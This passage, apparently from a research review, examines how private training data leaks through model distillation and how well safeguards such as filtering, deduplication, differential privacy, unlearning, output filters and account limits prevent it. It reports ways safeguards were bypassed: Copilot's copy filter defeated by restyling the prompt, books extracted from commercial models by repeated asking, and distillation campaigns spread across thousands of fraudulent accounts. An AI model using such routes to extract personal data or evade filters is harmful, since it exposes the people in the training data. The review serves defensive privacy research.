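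The effect may also depend on how the builder trains the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), as its title states, attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA, as did König and colleagues. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle.

### When the builder controls the source

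A company that distills its own model can give the student much more than the source's answers. Zhao and Zhang tested a method for image models in which a generator, trained to match statistical properties of the source, creates the training images. The student then learns the source's predictions for those images. An outsider who can only send queries can't normally train such a generator.

The researchers used deliberately mislabeled photographs as canaries, because a model can reproduce the wrong labels only by memorizing them. At a 0.1% false positive rate, their test identified 43% of the canaries from the student, which had never seen the private photographs, and 100% from a model trained directly on them. In one case, the invented image looked nothing like the private one, but the source's scores for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999, so the student could learn the source's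 wrong label for the private photograph from the invented image.

On-policy distillation raises a different problem, because the developer may show private records to the source during teaching. Lu and colleagues give the example of confidential clinical annotations. The student never sees these annotations, but they influence the probabilities that the source assigns to the student's answer.

Lu and colleagues trained 15 students on mathematics, medical questions and programming. Their test compared each student's token probabilities with those of eight reference models. The average AUC was 0.875. At a 1% false positive rate, the test found between 21% and 74% of the records, depending on the student.

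A standard test would have missed most of this trace. For one mathematics student model, testing the probability it assigned to the record's reference answer gave an AUC of 0.516, barely above chance, because this kind of training does not directly teach the student to write that answer. The trace appeared only in parts of the student's own wording. In the same experiment, only 7% of tokens had a higher probability under the student than under every reference model.

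Hiding the student's probabilities did not remove the leak, since the AUC was still between 0.66 and 0.85 when the tester could see only which token the student chose at each point. But the tester also needed a lot of other information, including the full record, the source, the student's starting model, the training settings and similar data for the reference models.

In on-policy self-distillation, the same model acts as the source when it can see the reference solution and as the student when it can't. *OP-Print* (Li and Wang, 2026) found much weaker signals in this setting, with AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.61. Its tests did not use trained reference models, which may explain part of the gap. But Lu and colleagues also found less leakage from self-distillation than from distillation with a separate source when they compared the two on one model.

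Querying a deployed model doesn't give this kind of access. An outside distiller can't make the source consult its developer's private records, and a chat interface doesn't return probabilities for text the student wrote. In these experiments, the records at risk belong to whoever runs the distillation, and the source may never have trained on them. High scores therefore don't measure how much of a commercial model's training data passes to an outsider's student.

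### Detecting a record and recovering its content

The main results are easier to understand when grouped by what the builder receives. The scores come from different models, datasets and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Builder receives | Experiment | What the test looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Meeus and colleagues | Whether the source trained on a record | AUC of 0.62–0.74, from the text itself |
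| Text only | Dubiński and colleagues | A function that no answer described | Nothing beyond the format |
| Probabilities | Zhang and colleagues | Whether the source trained on a record | Best AUC of 0.64–0.83 across six methods, one of them text-only |
| Probabilities | Behrens and Zdeborová | Labels that no answer contained | Up to 65% correct with GPT-2 |
| Probabilities | Dubiński and colleagues | A function that no answer described | 38% of variation explained |
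| Predictions on images made to match the source | Zhao and Zhang | Whether the source trained on a canary | 43% found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
| Probabilities from a source that can see private records | Lu and colleagues | Whether the developer used a record in teaching | Average AUC of 0.875 |
| The same, with one model in both roles | Li and Wang | Whether the developer used a record in teaching | AUC of 0.55–0.61 |

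None of the text-only experiments recovered a private fact that the answers did not state. When an outsider distills a model through a chat interface, the better-supported risk is that hidden traces could let someone check whether the source trained on a record they already have. A publisher could use the same test to check whether a developer trained on its books.

A low score on a membership test doesn't prove that a record's content is safe. Zhang and colleagues found that membership tests worked best on creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, with AUCs close to 0.90, and worst on classification, summarization and questions about a supplied text, with AUCs under 0.60. The order was roughly reversed for extraction.

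Zhao and Zhang tested a method that compresses a private image collection into a small artificial one. A membership test on the resulting model identified only 1.5% of the canaries at a 0.1% false positive rate. Yet the artificial images looked so much like the private photographs that anyone who opened the files could have seen what the photographs showed.

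## Removing sensitive data from the source before it is distilled

A source's developer can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished model before any builder sends a query. Any protection this gives extends to every student. These safeguards vary greatly in strength. In a comparison from October 2026, a standard tool for removing personal details hardly reduced the leakage of planted secrets, while differentially private training brought leakage close to the level of a model that had never seen the secrets.

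### Filtering and rewriting the training data

Filtering removes whole documents, or the sensitive parts of them, before training. If a filter catches every copy of a record, the source can't repeat the record or carry any trace of it. Recognizing what is sensitive is the hard part. Most filters look for specified types of information, such as names, phone numbers and addresses.

*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) tested several safeguards on 5,000 artificial patient records. The researchers added 100 canaries, each a made-up patient who takes a drug with an invented name, such as Mabsartinib. Some canaries appeared once in the training data and others up to 64 times. After fine-tuning a model, the researchers gave it each canary's record up to the drug and ranked the true name against 6,300 other invented names. The table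 shows how often the true name came first.

| Safeguard | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing (placeholders replace names, addresses and similar details) | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish (training skips about a quarter of the tokens) | 53% | 37% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5, told to replace rare details | 5% | 1% |
| Rewriting by the small model Qwen3.5-4B, told to replace rare details | 24% | 6% |
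| Differentially private training, ε = 8 | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing failed because drug names are not on the list of personal details it removes. It removed patients' names, so a model could no longer learn which name went with which drug. But the paper's example record still contained the date of birth and the entire medical history, and someone who knew these could still identify the patient.

Rewriting requires a model to process every record, and it can introduce errors. In the same example, Qwen3.5-4B changed a miscarriage to an ectopic pregnancy and an intrauterine contraceptive to an oral one. A source trained on such records may repeat the errors and pass them on to its students. GPT-5.5 protected the canaries better, but the models trained on its rewrites predicted new medical records less well than those trained on Qwen's.

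Rewriting also gives no formal guarantee. When GPT-5.5 replaced rare details, the chance that Qwen would write a typical canary's drug name was below one in 100 billion. But the rewriting missed one canary, and Qwen wrote its drug name 0.5% of the time. The prompt contained the rest of the patient's record, so an ordinary query would produce the name far less often.

Developers often decide what to filter by testing a model and removing whatever it leaks. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, showed that this can expose other people's information. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text containing real email addresses, each appearing once. They then sent it 25,000 prompts, deleted every address it produced and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the remaining data. The new model produced addresses that the first had not.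 They repeated the process, and after four rounds of deletion the same prompts produced no more addresses. Retraining on unchanged data exposed fewer new addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the effect. The addresses that surfaced later had been close to memorized from the start.

Removing a whole category of data should work better than removing only the items a test finds. In the same study, a model trained on all the addresses leaked 283 of them under random sampling, while one trained on half leaked 57.

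A list of leaked items is also specific to the model that leaked them. When Borkar and colleagues trained small Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models on the same million web passages, no two models memorized the same passage. A developer who switches to another model family has to repeat the test.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated text more readily, so developers search their data for copies and keep one of each. In 2022 Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary web data and two on versions with duplicates removed. When run without a prompt, the two models trained without duplicates produced about a tenth as much memorized text as the other, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). The main drawback is the computing needed for the search.

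Exact matching misses copies with small changes, such as a different date or a corrected typo. Each near-duplicate adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, according to a summary of the research in *Merlin* (2026). *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined the Pile, a large public training set, and found that 10% of the sequences repeated 32 times also had more than 32 near-duplicates. If a passage has 32 exact copies and 32 near-duplicates, together they count as about 58 exact copies. Exact matching removes 31 and leaves the equivalent of about 27, so it roughly halves the exposure instead of cutting it to a thirty-second.

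Training can reintroduce repetition if it passes over the data more than once. Borkar and colleagues used web passages with no duplicated sequences but trained their source models on them three times. The models still memorized between 0.33% and 8.90% of the passages, depending on the model family.

A model distilled from a deduplicated source will inherit fewer licenses, Bible verses and other widely copied texts. Deduplication does not protect a phone number that appears in only one document, because there is no duplicate to remove.

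### Differentially private training

During ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter changes that would make the example more probable. Differentially private training caps the size of each example's gradient, adds up the gradients of a large batch, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. The cap limits how much any one example can change the model, and the noise hides that small change.

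Google's VaultGemma, with one billion parameters, was the largest openly released language model trained from scratch with differential privacy when it came out in 2025. It was still the standard example a year later, when a Google talk from June, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), presented it as proof that the method works at production scale. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each 1,024-token sequence. Google tested the model on about a million training samples and detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

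The cost in ability is large:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement reports that the noise added in differentially private training makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computing. Each update to VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences. Any student distilled from VaultGemma inherits its privacy guarantee, but few builders would choose to distill it because its abilities are comparable to GPT-2's.

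The guarantee's weakness for repeated secrets follows from its definition. Suppose two records contain the same secret, and remove them one at a time. Let P₀, P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities of some result, such as the model reciting the secret, with neither, one and both of the records removed. The definition gives P₀ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₂ + δ. Substituting the second into the first gives

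P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

If a secret appears in k records, the multiplier becomes e^(kε), so the secret's guarantee weakens from ε to kε. This matters for VaultGemma because Google included some documents up to seven times and counted each repeated sequence as a separate record.

| Copies of a sequence | Effective ε | Most members a test can flag while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members |
|---|---|---|
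| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 54.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 7 | 14 | over 99.999% |

For a sequence that appears three times, the formal guarantee gives almost no protection, and the only other evidence of protection is the finding that the model memorized nothing detectable. A developer can group the data by person instead, but Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* notes that this requires much more noise and that the problem gets worse with larger models.

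Private fine-tuning takes less compute and works with larger models, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters. Their ε of 512 was too high for the formal guarantee to be meaningful, but even canaries that appeared 64 times did not leak. One reason may be that the model learned very little. The private run made about 29 updates, based on the paper's batch sizes and two passes over the data, compared with 3,670 for ordinary fine-tuning. The resulting model also predicted new medical records less well than models trained with most of the other safeguards.

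A privately trained source may also give its students more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They then had it write articles on AI topics and checked each claim automatically. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 31.6% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8. The private result was about the same as before fine-tuning (32.9%). The private models generated false details in place of the facts they had failed to learn. In further tests, private models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data.

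This is hard to avoid, because the training procedure doesn't distinguish rare useful facts from rare private ones. A student model trained on the resulting answers would also learn the invented facts. The quality of the writing may suffer too. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) tested five models fine-tuned with differential privacy, one of them with 14 billion parameters, and found that they wrote worse.

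### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities. It takes much less compute than retraining, but the developer must know what to remove. Many methods also hide the knowledge without erasing it. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the knowledge often returns when a model answers the same question many times.

Most tests of unlearning have the model choose its most likely token at every step, so they miss answers that appear only occasionally under random sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and sampled up to 200 answers per question from a one-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer implied the correct answer.

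| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the authors | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on them | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The second row shows how much a model can get right by guessing. Training on the authors raised the single-answer score 11.9 percentage points above that level, and GradDiff removed only 2.7 of those points. A source model treated with GradDiff would still put much of the information that was meant to be removed into a student's training set.

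RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and trains it not to give the answers that leak. It does very well by this measure, but its leakage score is far below that of a model never trained on the material. Such a model would sometimes guess correctly, so avoiding the correct answers could itself reveal that the source was once trained on the material.

Unlearning that is too aggressive can damage the student as well as the source. *DUET* (2026) describes distilling from a source that had been put through gradient ascent, a method that trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. The student did poorly at forgetting the chosen material and inherited the source's loss of general knowledge.

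### Suppressed abilities that a new student does not inherit

Distillation can make unlearning more thorough under the right conditions. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) measured this by training each model on examples of the removed ability for 500 steps and tracking how quickly the model relearned it. A quick recovery suggests that the ability was still in the model's weights. They tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each update, and focused on the fastest recovery.

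In one of their two main tests, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. In the other, they trained a model with 300 million parameters on arithmetic and English text, then tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The researchers began with an ideal source, a model of the same size that had never been trained on the unwanted material. They trained two students to match its probabilities, one starting from the weights of the model that already had the unwanted ability and the other from random weights. Both matched the ideal source almost perfectly. But the first student relearned the ability quickly, while the second took about as long to learn it as the ideal source did. The two students therefore didn't have the same knowledge in their weights, even though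 they behaved almost identically.

In practice a developer has no such ideal source, so Lee and colleagues next made sources with three unlearning methods:

- Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the model's loss on unwanted examples and lowers it on the rest.
- Maximizing entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens when it processes unwanted text.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction on unwanted examples and keeps it close to the original on others.

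Maximizing entropy raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. Pure guessing among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give about 12.45, so the model was predicting Korean almost at random. Its loss on English barely changed. In arithmetic, the method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%.

The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a student with random starting weights, using all the original training text, including the Korean. The student relearned the ability more slowly than its source did in both tests and for all three methods. Some students were nearly as slow as a model trained only on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU on the arithmetic test, where the source had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems.

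A likely explanation is that the student can't learn Korean from a source that predicts it at random, and the student's weights, which start out random, contain no Korean to recover. The source's weights still contain Korean, but the student never receives them.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper variant called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

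new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise.

A larger α erases more of the old model, which slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

They also applied UNDO to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. Relearning slowed in every setup, but the average score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, was 4.88% lower. Other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving the MMLU score. The researchers suspect they repaired the model with too little text, since they used only 0.015% as much as in its original training.

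These experiments are weak evidence about personal records, because Korean is a broad ability that the model learned from a billion tokens, whereas a phone number may come from a single line. Relearning speed is also a poor test for a phone number, since training on the number would teach it to any model. A better test would train the student on other people's details and check whether the number returned, much as Li, Chen and colleagues did with email addresses.

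The students also matched the source's probabilities, which an outsider usually can't do, and the models were small. Most outsiders don't start from random weights. They fine-tune a model already trained on much of the web, and if that model memorized the same record, it is in the same position as the student that relearned quickly.

### Whether the source matters more than the method

The main argument for protecting the source before distillation is that every distillation method depends on what the source returns. If the source never trained on a record, no method can get the record from it, and a differential privacy guarantee on the source holds whichever method is used.

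The best safeguards also had larger measured effects than changing the distillation method. Private training cut the chance that Qwen would write the secret from a canary with 64 copies from 99% to below one in 100 billion. With one fixed source, changing the method made a 2.7-fold difference to inheritance in Borkar and colleagues' main experiment and at most about a fivefold difference to memorization in Singh's. The comparison is uneven, however, because the figures for private training describe a source and the others describe students.

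Borkar and colleagues' other results allow a rough comparison among students alone. They used probability distillation with three model families on the same web text:

| Family | Memorized by the source | Memorized by the student | Passages inherited by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33% | 0.07% | 18 |
| OLMo 2 | 8.90% | 0.09% | about 120 |
| Qwen3 | 3.45% | 0.26% | about 700 |

The last two counts are estimates based on the share of each student's memorized passages that came only from its source. With the method held constant, inheritance varied about fortyfold, far more than the 2.7-fold difference between methods. This supports the claim only in part, because the student's model family changed along with the source's. The student that inherited the most didn't come from the source that memorized the most, so a source's memorization rate alone is a poor predictor of what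 its students will inherit.

Scrubbing barely worked as a safeguard in Qwen, where the share of top-ranked secrets was 87% with scrubbing and 86% without it. A company distilling its own model would probably gain more by switching from text-only to probability distillation than by scrubbing.

The choice of distillation method can determine whether a student inherits something from its source. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) compared two ways of distilling the same unchanged image generator. Two chosen types of image each made up about 10% of the student's output with ordinary distillation, but neither exceeded 1.25% in any experiment that used an objective designed to leave them out. The second method needs examples of what to leave out, so it can't remove a private record that the builder doesn't know about.

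Scrubbing names, deleting duplicates and suppressing an answer can also leave hidden traces in the source's answers, like those Meeus and colleagues detected, because the source has still been trained on some version of the record. How much of a trace reaches the student depends on the distillation method, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with their hidden function. Of the safeguards described here, only complete filtering removes these traces, and only private training provably limits them.

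Both sides are partly right, because the effects of the safeguard and the distillation method multiply. If a source's answers contain 1,000 memorized passages that a student would not otherwise learn, then at the rates Borkar and colleagues measured, text-only distillation passes on about 26 of them and probability distillation about 9. A safeguard that keeps 99% of the passages out of the answers cuts both numbers to less than one, so the method hardly matters. A safeguard that stops only 10% leaves about 23 and 8, so the method matters more. A safeguard that stops about 64% reduces leakage as much as switching from text-only to probability distillation.

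None of the experiments described here varied both the safeguard and the distillation method. A direct test would train one source with a safeguard and one without, then distill each by both methods using the same prompts. For now, the claim is well supported for complete filtering and strong private training, but not for scrubbing or for unlearning that only suppresses answers. When the distiller is an outsider with a text-only interface, they can't switch to probability distillation, so the people in the training data have to rely on the source's developer to protect them.

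## Controls on what a deployed source returns

A source's developer can also leave the model as it is and control what passes through the query interface. This costs much less than retraining, and the developer can change the controls at any time. Each control lets certain kinds of text through:

| Control | What it examines | What it stops | What still reaches a builder's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
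| Refusal training | The request | Answers to requests that look like attempts to get personal data | Private details in answers to other requests |
| Filter for personal details | The answer | Details in a known format, such as email addresses | Details without a fixed format, such as a diagnosis |
| Filter for long matches | The answer, against an index of training text | Long exact copies of indexed text | Short copies, near-copies, paraphrases and text outside the index |
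| Withheld probabilities | Nothing | Probability distillation by outsiders | Every word of the answers |
| Account and volume limits | Accounts and traffic | Further queries from blocked accounts | Everything collected before the block |

### Refusals

Developers train chat models to decline requests for a private person's address or health details, but nothing in an ordinary query would trigger such a refusal. Someone who asks for a sample complaint letter may receive a real customer's letter, with the name included.

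Even direct requests often succeed. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused less than 9% of the time when Zhang and Mireshghallah asked it for Enron employees' email addresses. *Extracting books from production language models* describes an attempt to recover eleven in-copyright books from four commercial models. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, counting near-exact passages, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of each of two books. The researchers repeatedly asked for more of the text, which someone distilling a model for its coding skills would have no reason to do.

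When the source does refuse, the builder's quality filter usually deletes the refusal. The student then gets no private detail from that exchange, but also no example of refusing. A builder who kept the refusals could teach the student to refuse too, because a student can imitate refusals as it does other text.

*ParaPO* (2025) describes related training that teaches a model to reword memorized text. Each example pairs an original passage with a paraphrase, and the training favors the paraphrase. One version reverses this when an instruction permits copying, so the model can still quote on request. A student model can still learn a patient's illness from a reworded medical record, though rewording may satisfy a novelist whose main concern is copied sentences.

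### Filters on the answer

A filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer as the model writes it or once it is complete. One kind searches for personal details by their format. Like the scrubbing tool that Zhao and colleagues tested on training data, it misses any type of detail it wasn't set to look for. It also can't distinguish a private phone number from a shop's published one, because both have the same format. A strict setting therefore removes useful answers, while a lenient one lets private numbers through.

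The other kind of filter looks for long copies of training text. By 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an optional filter of this kind, which blocked suggestions that overlapped with public code by about 150 characters. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) gave Copilot the opening of a famous function from the video game Quake, and the filter blocked the rest. When they slightly changed the style of the code in the prompt, Copilot wrote the function in that style and the filter let it through. Even without a change of style, Copilot's output sometimes passed the filter because it contained small copying errors or different spacing.

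Copilot's training data and the details of its filter were secret, so the researchers built their own filter, MemFree, and tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data. MemFree keeps an index of ten-token runs from that data. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether the token would complete an indexed run, and if so, the model has to choose another. The index is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that occasionally reports a false match but never misses a real one, so MemFree blocks every exact copy of an indexed run.

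A near-copy can still pass MemFree if it differs by just one token in ten. A 50-token passage then keeps 45 of its original tokens, and most readers would call it the same passage. With MemFree running, the average similarity between the models' text and the original stayed around 0.6, on a scale where 1 is identical. Many of the near-copies that passed were lists of numbers. The filter may protect phone numbers better than prose, because a single wrong digit makes a phone number useless, while a few changed words in a paragraph about someone's illness would probably hide nothing.

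The index is also incomplete. Ippolito and colleagues reduced it from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6 by leaving out text that was not repeated. In their experiments, it included only runs that occurred at least ten times. This is a sensible way to catch most copying, but it misses any phone number that appears in only one document. Even with a complete index, checking for ten-token runs would catch an eight-token phone number only if some of the surrounding words also matched. Checking for shorter runs would catch more, but the researchers warn that it would also block many common phrases.

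Newer filters rewrite the answer to address near-copies. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) introduces BloomScrub, which finds copied quotes in a finished answer and has a second model reword them. It repeats these steps for up to a set number of rounds and withholds the answer if long quotes remain. According to the paper, these steps "do not ensure total compliance". Like *ParaPO*, BloomScrub changes the wording but may leave the content intact.

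A filter that blocks runs of 50 tokens may still let through 30-token pieces of the same passage in different answers. Liu and colleagues showed that a model can reconstruct passages from such pieces. A student trained on filtered answers could do the same, although none of the studies described here tested this.

### A small miss rate over millions of answers

A filter that rarely fails on any one answer can still let private text into a large dataset. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a private detail and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those (both rates are invented). Any single answer then has a one in 10 million chance of carrying a private detail past the filter. In 16 million answers, about 1,600 would contain a private detail, and the filter would miss 1.6 of them on average. It would have about a 20% chance (0.999¹⁶⁰⁰) of catching all 1,600. In 151 million answers, it would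 miss about 15.

This calculation treats the misses as independent, but a filter tends to miss the same thing every time. If it doesn't recognize one country's phone number format, it will miss every copy of a number in that format. A filter with a very low average miss rate could therefore still pass all 16 copies of one person's number, and in the earlier worked example of retention, 16 copies gave the student a 95% chance of writing the whole number.

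### Withholding token probabilities

If a provider returns only text, outsiders cannot use ordinary distillation on the model's output probabilities. This also prevents some hidden transfer, such as the transfer of the secret function in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment.

Withholding probabilities does not protect a passage that the source writes out in full. It might even increase copying, because outsiders then have to train on the source's exact words instead of matching its probabilities. In Borkar and colleagues' main experiment, text-only training passed on more of the harder passages than matching probabilities did.

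Hiding probabilities also doesn't stop every attack on the source's training data. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a face-recognition model that returned only the name of the person it recognized, with no confidence score. An attacker who refined an artificial image over many queries could still produce a recognizable likeness of a chosen person 73% of the time. The paper's defense has the model classify many slightly altered copies of each image and return the most common result. This cut the attack's success rate to 4% at the strongest setting, and to 21% at a milder setting that kept the model's accuracy at 98.4%.

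This protection did not work as well against distillation. When Jin and colleagues distilled an image classifier with the same protection, the student's accuracy fell along with the source's, so the protection seems to have come partly from worse answers. They conclude that smoothing can hide how an answer responds to tiny changes in a query, but that a student can still learn the broad pattern from many queries.

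They also report that smoothing preserved accuracy better than differentially private training at similar attack rates. But their private models had ε values above three million, far too high for any meaningful privacy guarantee, so the result is little evidence of how smoothing compares with well-protected training. Smoothing also has no simple equivalent for a page of text, because it works by returning the most common label.

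### Limits on accounts and query volume

Providers also look for distillation in traffic patterns. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that generate far more traffic than their price would suggest. A provider can then slow or close the account.

A cap on queries per account does little against a distiller with many accounts. The February campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000), which a busy ordinary customer could easily exceed. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. Providers therefore have to identify which accounts are related, and the agencies recommend sharing intelligence with cloud platforms and resellers to do so.

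Query volume is also a poor guide to how much private text a builder collects, because that amount depends heavily on the subject of the queries. Singh's experiment used only 10,000 training examples, and a campaign of that size might go unnoticed.

When blocking works, though, it can reduce retention by a larger percentage than the share of queries it stops. If a campaign would have collected 16 copies of a phone number and the provider stops 90% of its queries, the builder will collect an average of 1.6 copies. In the worked example, a student trained on four copies had about a 4-in-100,000 chance of writing the number.

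The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training. This may not protect people in the source's training data, because a provider could weaken the reasoning in an answer but leave a memorized address in place. According to the advisory, distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

### What the developers report

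In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that this figure counts reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards its answer.

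According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic restricts access to Claude's reasoning, uses a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts more expensive by tightening limits and charging for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. The company says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that figure doesn't measure how many extraction attempts the classifier misses. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects or estimates.

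Anthropic concentrates on reasoning because distillers value it more than final answers. In Anthropic's test, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems to fix. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Distillers may therefore still find summaries and answers worth collecting, and either can contain memorized text.

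OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, describes an effort, begun in early July or before, to extract its models' protected reasoning. The company says the operators did not gain direct access to stored user conversations.

Both companies are mainly protecting their models' capabilities, but hiding the reasoning could also reduce leaks of training data. OpenAI notes that protected reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer. For example, a model might recall someone's address while reasoning but leave it out of its reply, so a builder who saw only the reply would not collect it. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* also warns that reasoning can contain private information, and says that on several recent models only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. The page discusses transcripts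 that customers share or leak, so the private information it refers to may come from the conversation and not from training.

Neither company reports how much memorized training text its defenses kept out of distillers' datasets. The 90 to 99% figure doesn't measure this, because every account that remained open would still receive an address that appeared in a final answer. If a defense cut the number of answers collected by 99% and the remaining queries were of the same kind, the expected number of memorized passages would also fall by about 99%. Cutting only the reasoning removes only the passages that appear in it.

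### Permitted distillation

Defenses against mass querying target distillers who lack permission. Anthropic defines distillation attacks as campaigns that the original model's developers did not authorize, and OpenAI also calls the practice unauthorized. A customer with permission to train a student on the answers would pass these defenses by design, and may collect the same memorized text as an unauthorized distiller. Only refusals and filters on the content of each answer would help keep that text out of the customer's student.

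When a company distills its own model, its engineers can collect answers directly from the model, before any filter has run. Unless they apply the public service's filter to the training set, the student may learn text that the filter would have withheld from customers.

### The filter stays with the source

A private detail that the filter misses is more dangerous in the student than in the source, because the student learns the detail but does not inherit the filter.

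A student can reveal private data more often than its source does if only the source's answers are filtered. In an invented example, a source gives a man's phone number half the time when asked for it, and its filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 of those answers, so users see the number in 0.05% of answers. The student's builder trains it on several answers that the filter missed and adds no filter to the student. If the student learns to give the number a quarter of the time, its users see it 500 times as often as the source's users do, even though the student gives it half as often as the source does before filtering. The gap grows as the source's filter improves, provided that enough answers with the number still get through for the student to learn it.

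A student can imitate some of what a filter does. For example, if the filter replaces phone numbers with a placeholder, the student may learn to write the placeholder. But if the filter withholds the whole answer, the student has nothing to imitate. The student's builder can add a filter for common types of personal detail, but a filter that catches long matches with the source's training text needs an index of that text, which an outside builder doesn't have.

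## What the builder of the student can filter, test and delete

The builder of a student has the prompts, the collected answers, the training program and the finished model, but usually not the source's training data. With these, the builder can remove a lot of private text but can't prove that none is left. In one experiment, removing 706 of a million passages cut the number the student memorized to four, but the researchers already knew which passages to remove.

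### Searching the collected answers

The easiest check is to search the answers for details with a fixed format, such as email addresses. A language model can then flag names, diagnoses and anything else in the remaining answers that seems to concern a real person.

A builder can use a stricter check than a provider can. Suppose again that one answer in 10,000 contains a private detail, so a set of 16 million includes 1,600 such answers. A check that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others would leave 80 private answers and discard about 320,000 useful ones. The builder can replace the discarded answers by sending more prompts, whereas a provider that blocked 2% of harmless answers would annoy its customers.

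The builder can also compare the source's answers with one another. An invented email address in a sample letter will often differ from one answer to the next, while a memorized address is more likely to recur. The builder can therefore sort the addresses by how many answers contain each one and start with the most frequent. Someone still has to check the list, because stock placeholders recur too.

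Removing repeated details helps even if nobody knows which ones are private. In the worked example of retention, a student had a 95% chance of writing a phone number after training on 16 copies, but only about 2 in a billion after training on one. A builder can get most of that benefit by keeping only one answer containing each number. Ordinary deduplication compares whole answers and would keep all 16, so the builder's program has to compare the phone numbers instead.

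These searches work poorly on facts without distinctive wording. For example, neighbors may recognize a patient from an account of an illness even if it contains no names.

### Predicting what a student will memorize

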